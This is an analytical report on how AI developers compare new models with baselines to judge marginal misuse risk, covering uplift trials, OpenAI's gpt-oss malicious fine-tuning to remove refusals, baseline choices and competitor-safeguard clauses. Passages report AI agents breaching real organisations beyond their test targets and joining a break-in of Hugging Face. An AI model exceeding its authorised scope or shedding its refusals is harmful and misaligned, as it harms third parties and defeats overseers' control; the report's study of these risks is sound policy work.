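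Modest gains on separate tasks could also combine into a larger gain on a whole project. If a project had five independent steps and a model made success at each one 1.2 times as likely, overall success would be about 2.5 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated a smaller gain, 1.32 times, for the three core tasks together, but a real attempt would involve more steps than they tested.

The volunteers may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to the model. Newer models and specialised biology tools have since appeared. But the trial also made the work easier, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

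In Zhang's study, by contrast, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The most likely explanation for the difference is that models are better at supplying knowledge than at teaching hands-on skills. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A developer that tested only computer-based tasks could therefore overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory, though the result might be a fair guide to harms that happen entirely on a computer.

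A laboratory task can also be too easy to show how much a model helps. In the pilot behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), most volunteers could make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, without AI, which left little room for improvement. The pilot's report recommends replacing formal statistical tests with detailed descriptions of how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently need a yes-or-no answer from such studies. That is reasonable for research, but a comparative standard requires a yes-or-no answer, and a description cannot show that the added risk is within a margin.

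### Testing an open model at its worst

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as it could, and compared the result with other models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI did this because users can retrain a model whose weights are public, so the safeguards may not survive.

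They called this "malicious fine-tuning". First, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises. They had in mind an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power who could not build such a model from scratch.

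OpenAI used its own o3 as the closed model for comparison. For biology, it used a version without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking o3. The biology comparison also included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Comparison | Biology | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| With o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others; about equal on average in external tests | Lower on every test where the models' scores differed |
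| With open-weight models | Generally the most capable; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing in external tests | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. OpenAI considered these findings when it decided to release the model.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models in its comparison the way it fine-tuned gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and overestimated how much risk gpt-oss added. Other limitations could make the estimate too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have drawn out all of gpt-oss's abilities, that many of their tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, and that some tests had margins of error several points wide.

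Some tests required a model to complete an attack from start to finish in a simulated computer network. Every model scored zero unless it received hints, so the scores without hints could not show whether one model was much closer to succeeding than another.

The comparison with o3 also left out differences in access. An attacker using o3 has to go through OpenAI, which can monitor and block accounts, but anyone can download gpt-oss and run it unobserved. Testing a version of o3 that never refuses makes the comparison fair on capability, but assumes a real attacker could get that much help from the public version. If jailbreaking o3 is difficult, releasing gpt-oss adds more risk than the scores suggest.

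Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because each open release in a series could add little risk while the total still reaches a dangerous level.

### Adjusting the assessment to the frontier

Developers can also use a comparison to decide how much testing a model needs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, propose this approach for open-weight models. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.AI. It has three tiers:

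- **Above the best closed models:** the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
- **Level with them:** standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
- **Well below them:** simplified tests and self-governance by the industry and the open-source community.

This puts the most effort into the releases most likely to give attackers something new. But, as with the EU Code's security exemption, other companies' progress can reduce a developer's duties. Once the best closed models improve, an open model that would have needed the standardised tests might need only the simplified ones, even though it can do just as much harm.

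The tier descriptions give no figure for "well below". Open models typically trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months, according to research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, so whether most open releases fall into the lightest tier could depend on how a developer reads the phrase.

Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line", meaning an outcome they consider unacceptable. The tiers do not decide whether a developer may release a model. They argue that capability thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards. They describe Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a middle course between releasing a model and withholding it. Approved security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety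 evaluations.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

The gpt-oss study also shows how a developer can reuse its assessment of an earlier model. OpenAI's safety framework defines a "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below this level, so if the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below the level too.

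The comparison with o3 is stronger than a claim that a model is no worse than its predecessor, because o3 was rated against an absolute threshold. But any mistake in that rating carries over to gpt-oss. The choice of o3 also mattered because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so showing that gpt-oss was no more capable than ChatGPT Agent would not have placed it below the threshold.

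Tse and colleagues are wary of relying on an earlier assessment after a model has changed. They recommend that developers retest whatever could be affected by a material change in the training data, later stages of training, architecture, tools or release method.

*MARIA*, the CSIRO framework by Chen and colleagues for comparing systems without knowing the right answers, proposes measuring a new system against an old one in three ways: how consistent each system's answers are, for example when a question is reworded; how capable each is on standard tests; and how the two perform against each other in games, such as trying to change each other's opinion.

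These measurements need some adjustment for severe risks. Chen and colleagues treat a more consistent system as less risky, but a model that helps with a cyberattack every time is more dangerous than one that helps only occasionally. They also convert the scores so that higher values mean greater stability or performance, which suits an office choosing a system to grade applications. For misuse, greater capability should count as greater potential for harm, as they acknowledge elsewhere. An evaluator who kept the original scoring could rate a more dangerous new model as better than its predecessor.

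Measures of agreement between systems may be invalid if one system has learned from the other's data. This is a particular problem for successive models from one company, because developers often use an older model's output to train a newer one. The new model may then repeat the old one's mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to estimate a new version's uplift without running a trial for each version. Researchers would run trials on several older models and use the results to derive a formula that estimates uplift from benchmark scores. With one benchmark, the formula for the uplift ratio might be *U* = 0.4 + 0.02 × *score*. A model scoring 50 would have an estimated ratio of 1.4, and a successor scoring 60 would have one of 1.6. If the estimate exceeded a limit set in advance, the developer would run a new trial.

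The method needs far more trials than anyone has published. Hong and colleagues' trial took eight weeks, and it produced only one estimate for all the models combined, because participants could switch between models from three companies. A formula with four benchmarks would need results from at least five models, and many more to be reliable. The estimates would also be least reliable for a new model that scored higher than any model in the trials, which is when a developer would most need them.

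## What should a new model be compared with?

An uplift figure is the difference between two measurements, so it depends on the baseline as much as on the model. When OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological risk, its baseline already included o3 and several strong open-weight models. A person who had only a search engine might have gained far more from gpt-oss, but a comparison between models could not have measured that gain.

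The five main options for the baseline are no AI, the world at a fixed past date, the developer's own last model, the best model now available, and a person doing the task. Each comparison answers a different question, and some need evidence that a developer can't easily get.

### No AI, or the world at a past date

A comparison with no AI shows the total harm that AI models make possible. The evidence can come from an uplift study whose control group has no access to language models, or from estimates of how often people succeed without them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses estimates. It first estimates every quantity in an attack scenario for attackers without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and case studies. At least one expert in the field reviews each scenario in full. Such estimates are likely to be better for cyberattacks, which happen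 constantly, than for biological attacks, which are rare.

A true no-AI control group is getting harder to find. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and many volunteers have already learned things from chatbots. If that knowledge helps the control group, the new model will seem to add less than it does.

The second candidate is the world at a fixed date, for example with the tools people had in 2023. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of how its members set limits, calls this a "static historical standard". This baseline captures any increase in risk since that date, including increases unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, more people will succeed at making a pathogen even without a model, and a comparison with 2023 will attribute that increase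 to the model. The evidence about 2023 also has to exist already, because nobody can run a new trial in that year.

The advantage of a past date is that the baseline stays put when other developers release stronger models.

### The developer's last model, or the best one available

Comparing a new model with the developer's previous one shows whether an update makes things worse for people who already use that developer's products. This evidence is the easiest to get, because the developer has both models and can run the same tests on them. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 assessment in which the UK AI Security Institute compared Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the earlier version.

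But the result depends on how dangerous the developer's previous model was. Suppose two companies want to release equally dangerous models on the same day, but one company's previous model was almost as dangerous and the other's was harmless. The first company's new model adds little danger, while the second's adds a lot. A rule based on this comparison would allow the first release and block the second, rewarding the first company for having taken more risk in the past.

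The best model now available is a better baseline for estimating what a release would change. The best model here is the one most useful for causing the harm in question, which may not be the one with the highest general scores. To use this baseline, a developer has to know what its competitors' models can do and how well their safeguards work. Williams and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Developers struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For competitors' models, a developer may have to rely on published results that are incomplete, come from different tests or exaggerate performance, and competitors may keep some safeguards secret. If a developer overestimates a competitor's model, it will underestimate the risk its own model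 adds.

It is not always clear which models count as available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* asks whether the baseline should include the company's own existing systems or only those of its competitors. If it includes the company's own, one risky release makes the added risk of the next look smaller. The paper also asks whether the baseline should include systems that competitors are expected to release. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that would let 6% of attacks succeed, and each expects the other to release its model within months. Each could argue that its own release adds almost no risk, and both forecasts would come true because both companies acted on them.

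### A person doing the task

Comparing a model with human specialists shows whether it has their skills, which matters because the shortage of specialists is one of the things that prevents attacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic defined its red line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in terms of human expertise. The paper recommends a lower limit for open-weight models, such as halfway to expert level.

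A model can be compared with a group of people who take the same test under fair conditions. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators need to be more rigorous and open about these groups for the comparison to be meaningful, and they provide a reporting checklist. The choice of people can decide the result. A mediocre model could appear to have reached expert level if the evaluator recruits students and calls them experts, while a dangerous model could appear to be far below that level if the evaluator recruits the best specialists in the world.

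A model can also match a specialist's skill without posing the same risk. There are few specialists, and hardly any of them want to attack anyone. A model with half their skill could be more dangerous than all of them, because it can help anyone who has access to it.

### One model, two verdicts

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, sorts baselines into two types. A **pre-AI baseline** is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A **post-AI baseline** includes the most dangerous models already available.

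The choice of baseline can reverse a decision. Suppose that an attempted attack succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 4% of the time with the best of today's models and 4.5% of the time with a new model, and that the standard allows an increase of one percentage point. The new model fails if it is compared with the pre-AI baseline, which it exceeds by 3.5 points, but passes if it is compared with the post-AI baseline, which it exceeds by 0.5 points. With 200 attempts a year, those increases amount to seven extra successful attacks and one, respectively.

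The table adds invented figures for the other three baselines.

| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | Added by the new model | Change in successes per 200 attempts | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 | 0.5% | 4 points | 8 more | No |
| No AI, today | 1% | 3.5 points | 7 more | No |
| Developer's own last model | 3% | 1.5 points | 3 more | No |
| Best model now available | 4% | 0.5 points | 1 more | Yes |
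| A specialist working without AI | 30% | −25.5 points | 51 fewer | Yes |

The last row is the least useful for deciding whether to release the model, because the 200 attackers are not specialists and withholding the model would not make them specialists.

The 0.5-point figure is the right one for a claim about what the new model adds, because attackers would otherwise use the 4% model. But no developer has to account for the three-point increase from 1% to 4%. The developers of earlier models may each have passed the same test by adding only a little.

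Whether it is reasonable to disregard those three points depends on whether anyone can still remove them. If the 4% model is open-weight, nobody can, and withholding the new model won't bring the rate back down to 1%. If the 4% model is closed, its developer can withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points to this difference when it argues that developers should not compare a new model only with other available models. It warns of a "slippery slope", especially for open-weight releases. A post-AI baseline treats the existing risk as fixed, even when the developer making the comparison could reduce it by fixing its own older product.

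### Which baselines developers use

The Frontier Model Forum described its members' baselines as of June 2025:

| Developer | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | The world of 2023 for the first assessment, before safeguards; other developers' models when reconsidering which safeguards to require |
| Google | Other widely available models, when adjusting security levels |
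| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other developers' leading models |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| OpenAI | Other developers' released models, when adjusting safeguards |

Several of these policies would let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Some also give a clearer answer than others in the example above. Under Microsoft's policy, the comparison includes the 4% model if it is open-weight. Amazon's policy gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, and Williams and colleagues think other models might count too, so the added risk under that policy could be 3.5 or 0.5 percentage points.

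Anthropic's policy used both types of baseline, in a sensible order. Anthropic first compared a model with the 2023 baseline, so a model that let 4.5% of attacks succeed would count as dangerous enough to need safeguards, however many similar models were on the market. It considered other developers' models only later, when deciding whether it could require less. A developer that started with the post-AI baseline might conclude that its model added too little risk to need safeguards.

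The Forum gives three reasons to be wary of static standards. Such standards could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others continue with weaker safeguards, they may be impossible to sustain without industry-wide or international rules, and they don't account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. The first two may be good reasons for a company not to act on a pre-AI measurement, but they don't make the measurement wrong. A developer can fix the third problem by testing a no-AI group with today's equipment, without adding other companies' models to the baseline.

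The Forum also acknowledges the drawbacks of a post-AI baseline. Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, which it calls "risk creep", and an irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model. It suggests that developers could commit to standards at least as strict as "the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards for others to check. This would help if "current" meant the standards of June 2025, but if it meant the standards at the time of each release, the commitment would weaken whenever the industry's standards did.

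Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with most mature safety-critical industries, which judge products against a stable baseline and acceptability criteria set in advance. They think the lack of a shared baseline among AI developers could create a false sense of safety. Two companies might each report a "small marginal risk" when one is comparing its model with a search engine and the other with the most dangerous model on the market.

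Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline would take almost no effort. Chen and colleagues go a little further in *MARIA* and recommend reporting the difference from every declared baseline, which can include the previous system, people working alone and no system at all. A developer that reported both "3.5 points" and "0.5 points" would let readers see what the new model adds and how much risk had built up before it.

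The third recommendation is much harder to follow. Somebody has to decide what total would be unacceptable, a decision developers can avoid under a comparative standard. The preparations also have to begin before anyone publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

### Was the reference ever acceptable?

In the example, the new model passes the post-AI comparison because 0.5 points is a small addition to 4%. But perhaps nobody decided that 4% was acceptable. The models that produced it may have reached the market before any standards existed, or because their developers compared them with something worse.

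Chen and colleagues note that people who run an existing system may resist an evaluation that could discredit it. AI developers have the same incentive, since a company that finds its reference model unacceptable may have to withdraw a product that is earning money. NTIA and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* both conclude that existing risk does not justify adding more. *marginal risk is bs* similarly objects that marginal risk, as an institution, gives unacceptable risk-taking a respectable justification.

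A record of use can be evidence of safety, but how much it shows depends on how many chances the harm had to occur and whether anybody would have noticed. If something has had *n* independent chances to go wrong and never has, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below about 3/*n*. For example, if reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen medical conversations with a chatbot and find no seriously harmful advice, the rate of such advice is probably below 1 in 1,000. This is good evidence, and a successor that does equally well on the same check has matched a tested reference.

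Now suppose that 200 people have tried to use the chatbot to plan a biological attack and none has succeeded. The same rule puts the success rate below about 1.5%, which is not reassuring when one success could kill thousands. If only 20 people have tried, the success rate could be as high as 14%. In practice, nobody knows how many people have tried, so the absence of successes might mean that the model is safe or that there have been few attempts.

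Two disclosures in 2026 changed what developers can claim about some of the models a new model might be compared with. In July, Anthropic disclosed that two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. That month, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined it.

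Some of Anthropic's misconfigured tests dated back to April, so the public record may have shown no breaches for as long as three months after the first one. Anyone who chose one of these models as a reference during that time would have relied on an incorrect record.

Both incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how often the same models would attack a real organisation while doing ordinary work. Human mistakes in setting up Anthropic's tests also contributed. But the incidents are strong evidence that the models could go beyond their intended targets, and that their developers' precautions did not reliably stop them. This undermines the claim that the models are acceptable references for cyberattacks or loss of control, and under the EU Code it could give reasonable grounds to believe that their risks are unacceptable. The incidents are barely relevant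 to biological weapons, so a comparison with the same models might still be valid for that risk.

A developer whose reference has failed in this way has to show that the new model is better at staying within its limits, rather than equally good, and that the improvement is large enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. The developer can no longer use the reference to decide how large an improvement is enough.

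## Does a competitor's weaker safeguard justify relaxing one's own?

Several AI developers say in their safety frameworks that they may relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, allowed this only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, had no such clause. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen published frameworks stated or implied this idea.

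### What the clauses allow

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability: High, and above it Critical, where a model could open up an unprecedented route to severe harm. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards for that type of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" what has happened, and then meet three conditions:

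1. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Critics objected to the clause when it came out (Fortune, 2025), but a less prominent passage in the same framework may matter more. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this step, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a decision without public acknowledgement.

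The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. In its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention competitors' safeguards.

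OpenAI covers its legal duties, including those under the EU Code, in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under this framework, OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk. One of the framework's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools, so a competitor's newer model doesn't reduce the measured help. Where the framework applies, OpenAI would have to meet an absolute standard even if the competitor clause allowed it to relax a safeguard.

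Anthropic has changed its position more. Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The reason given was that the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic "would be small". Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and to press the US government to regulate.

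Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this clause in February with version 3. In the version that took effect in July, Anthropic no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers do. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against people with basic scientific training making known biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers be able to withstand theft attempts by leading states, but Anthropic itself promises only research projects aimed at that level of security.

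An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a commitment. Models count as "highly capable" if they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if they coincide with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
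| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The old clause described when Anthropic could lower its safeguards, while the appendix describes when it must keep them high. None of the appendix's three situations covers a careless competitor close behind, which is when a commitment would be hardest to keep. The second commitment also requires strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors, so it would not apply if four had excellent safeguards and a fifth did not. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It clarified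 in April that it can pause whenever it thinks that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), so the decision in those cases is left to its judgement at the time.

The new policy is stricter about disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that analyses the absolute risk remaining after safeguards. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also:

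- compare its models and safeguards with its competitors';
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- set out the benefits of continuing;
- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. The report would let readers see both the total risk and Anthropic's addition to it. However, the policy does not set a level of total risk above which Anthropic can no longer use the marginal argument.

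Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, its adoption of some safeguards could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The September version dropped that provision but still allows weaker protection against theft if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

Meta's February 2025 framework uses comparison to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to count as "critical". It counts only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. Suppose two companies have models that could each help the same group make a pathogen. Neither model is essential, because the group could use the other, so both could fall below the threshold. If only one such model existed, the danger would be about the same, but the model would meet the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it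 is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### Why a developer might relax its safeguards

Safeguards against misuse do little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people want to attack hospital networks, and two models could help them. Of those who get help from either model, 10% will succeed. The first model has no effective safeguards, while the second blocks everyone. If all 100 people use the first model, 10 succeed. If the second developer removes its safeguards, some may switch models, but 10 still succeed.

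Safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the workloads it monitors. Filters that block dangerous requests also turn away some legitimate biologists and security researchers. If the safeguards make nobody safer, the developer could do more good by spending the money on something else.

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to improve safety while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence others. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

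The risk of falling behind is a stronger argument against a long pause than against individual safeguards. A developer that stopped training for two years would probably fall behind, but one that kept a filter on biology questions would probably not. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in summer 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, so a leading developer can bear at least a short delay. The argument also depends on the careful developer using its position well, and developers have a strong incentive to believe that they would.

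### Can a developer show that the danger already exists?

To use the first argument, a developer must establish that the competitor's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks do not explain how companies would establish any of this. If a developer were 80% confident in each claim, and its chances of being wrong were independent, it would be only about 51% confident in all three.

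A developer's mistakes about a competitor's safeguards are also likely to favour relaxing its own. If it overlooks some of the competitor's safeguards, or doesn't recognise that a different technique gives equivalent protection, it will underestimate them. Companies could reduce these errors by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

The third step also needs a definition of "meaningful" (or "small", the word Anthropic used in version 2.2), and that definition depends on how much damage an attack would do.

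Errors in judging competitors could weaken everyone's safeguards even if every developer followed OpenAI's conditions. Suppose two developers both have safeguards that score 90 out of 100, but each underestimates the other's score by 10 points and aims to stay 2 points ahead. The first estimates the second's score at 80 and lowers its own to 82. The second then estimates the first's score at 72 and lowers its own to 74. Each believes it is more protective than the other, and nothing in this process stops the decline. If both measured accurately, neither would have a reason to lower its score.

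A careless developer could also lower other companies' standards quickly. Under OpenAI's clause, a company whose safeguards scored 90 could drop to just above a competitor's 30. It would still be more protective than the competitor, but far less protective than before. Small relaxations could add up over many releases.

### When misuse stays at the same level

Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards leaves the level of misuse unchanged only if certain conditions hold. Williams and colleagues list three.

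The first assumption is that attackers know about the riskier model. But people often use the best-known product, and a competitor's model may have capabilities that haven't been publicised. In the hospital example, suppose 40 of the 100 attackers know only about the safeguarded model. While its safeguards are in place, those 40 get no help, and 6 of the other 60 succeed. If the developer removes the safeguards, 10 of the 100 succeed, an increase of two-thirds, even though a model with no safeguards was already available.

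For a competitor's weaker safeguard to justify relaxing one's own, attackers must also be able to switch easily to the competitor's model. Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a chatbot to an open-weight model can require expensive hardware and technical skill. An attacker who already uses one company's product may not bother to switch.

The third condition is that attackers gain nothing extra from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, citing Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), who studied how attackers can misuse combinations of individually safe models. For example, an attack might require finding a security flaw and then writing convincing messages to staff. Suppose the competitor's model succeeds at the first step 50% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and the safeguarded model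 would have the reverse rates without its safeguards. If the steps are independent, either model alone would give an attacker a 5% chance of success, so the two look equally dangerous. But an attacker who could use each model for its stronger step would have a 25% chance, so removing the safeguards would make success five times as likely.

The case for safeguards can also be weaker when attackers combine models. An attacker may be able to ask a well-protected model only for the parts of a task that look harmless and use an unprotected model for the rest, so refusals protect less than they seem to. This may be a reason to design better safeguards, such as monitoring for suspicious sequences of requests, but a developer that couldn't do so would have a better argument for dropping an ineffective filter.

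The companies' argument is therefore most convincing when a competitor's model is well known, easy to use and at least as good as their own at every step of an attack. A popular open-weight model could meet this description.

### Accidents and loss of control

For most accidents, a competitor's weaker safeguard does not justify relaxing one's own, because doing so harms more of one's own users whatever the competitor does. Suppose two companies' chatbots each have 10 million users. One gives dangerous advice to 10 users in every million each year, and the other, with better safeguards, to 1 in every million. Together they harm 110 people a year. If the second company relaxes its safeguards to match the first, the total rises to 200, and all 90 additional people are its own users. Williams and colleagues cite encouraging suicide and harming users' mental health as examples of such risks.

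Loss of control also becomes more likely with each additional risky model. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models could exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, so two might be more than twice as dangerous as one.

OpenAI's costly new monitoring is meant to address these risks. It looks for models gaining unauthorised access, stealing data or trying to defeat safeguards during training, testing and use. If a competitor doesn't monitor its models, OpenAI has a financial reason to cut this expense but no safety reason, because the competitor's lapse doesn't stop OpenAI's own agents from attacking someone.

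### Individual and collective responsibility

One developer's contribution to the total risk looks smaller when the other developers are more dangerous. Suppose three developers each have an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, and it falls to 1 − (1 − *p*)² if one developer stops.

| Each developer's risk | Total with three | Total with two | Reduction if one stops | Three such reductions added together |
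|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 1.99% | 0.98 points | 2.94 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 19% | 8.1 points | 24.3 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 96% | 3.2 points | 9.6 points |

If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, one that stops removes about a third of the total risk, so it can't claim that its contribution is negligible. If each has an 80% chance, one that stops lowers the total by only 3.2 points, from 99.2% to 96%. All three can truthfully say this about themselves, but their contributions add up to only 9.6 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. When the individual risks are small, the contributions measured this way add up to almost all of the total.

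A developer might reply that stopping alone would only lower the chance of disaster from 99.2% to 96%, and that it would lose any chance to improve the outcome by making its own system safer or persuading others. There is also a precedent in biosecurity for considering what others are doing. Williams and colleagues note that researchers in that field sometimes treat the risk of one more laboratory working with a virus as relatively low if several already do, although those laboratories are under strict regulatory oversight.

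Critics can reply that the other developers are also making a choice, and that each is using the others as its excuse. If all three stopped, the risk would fall from 99.2% to zero. If they stopped one after another, the first would remove 3.2 percentage points, the second 16 and the third 80. The small benefit of stopping alone is therefore a reason to seek an agreement, but it does little to justify the total risk.

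Some courts also reject the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine operator could argue that the worker would have become ill without exposure at its mine, but in some jurisdictions each would still be liable. Williams and colleagues suggest an AI developer could face similar claims, especially if it had recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor.

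The calculation also assumes that the developers' risks are independent, which they probably aren't. Developers use similar methods, so they might all fail for the same reason. If three systems with a 1% risk always failed together, the total would be 1%, and removing one developer would not reduce it. But an additional competitor might also make the others hurry. If a third developer's presence raised everyone's risk from 1% to 1.5%, the total would be about 4.4%, compared with 2% for two developers, so its departure would remove more than half of the risk. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, so a developer can't assume that its contribution is small.

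A developer's promise to be careful if its competitors are can help when they would all prefer to slow down together. Anthropic's second commitment is such a promise, but it applies only once there is strong evidence that the relevant competitors are already containing the risk. If every developer made the same promise, they could all wait for one another indefinitely. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate.

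## Can a comparison cover a model with capabilities its predecessors lacked?

A comparison with an older model is much better evidence of safety when the new model is weaker than when it is stronger. Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model that can find flaws in a small website but can't break into a company's network, and has judged the risk of cyberattacks acceptable. If its next model does worse on every relevant task, and the safeguards and uses are the same, that judgement carries over, because the older model could already help an attacker do anything the new one could.

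If a new model can break into a network that its predecessor could not, the old assessment contains no evidence on how often such attacks would succeed or whether the developer's safeguards would stop them, because there was nothing to measure. Knowing that the new model is only slightly stronger doesn't help much. A rise from 60 to 65 on a benchmark may change nothing, or it may make the attack possible. This is why the EU Code requires that a "similarly safe" model bring no materially different risk scenario, and why US device law has a separate test for new technology.

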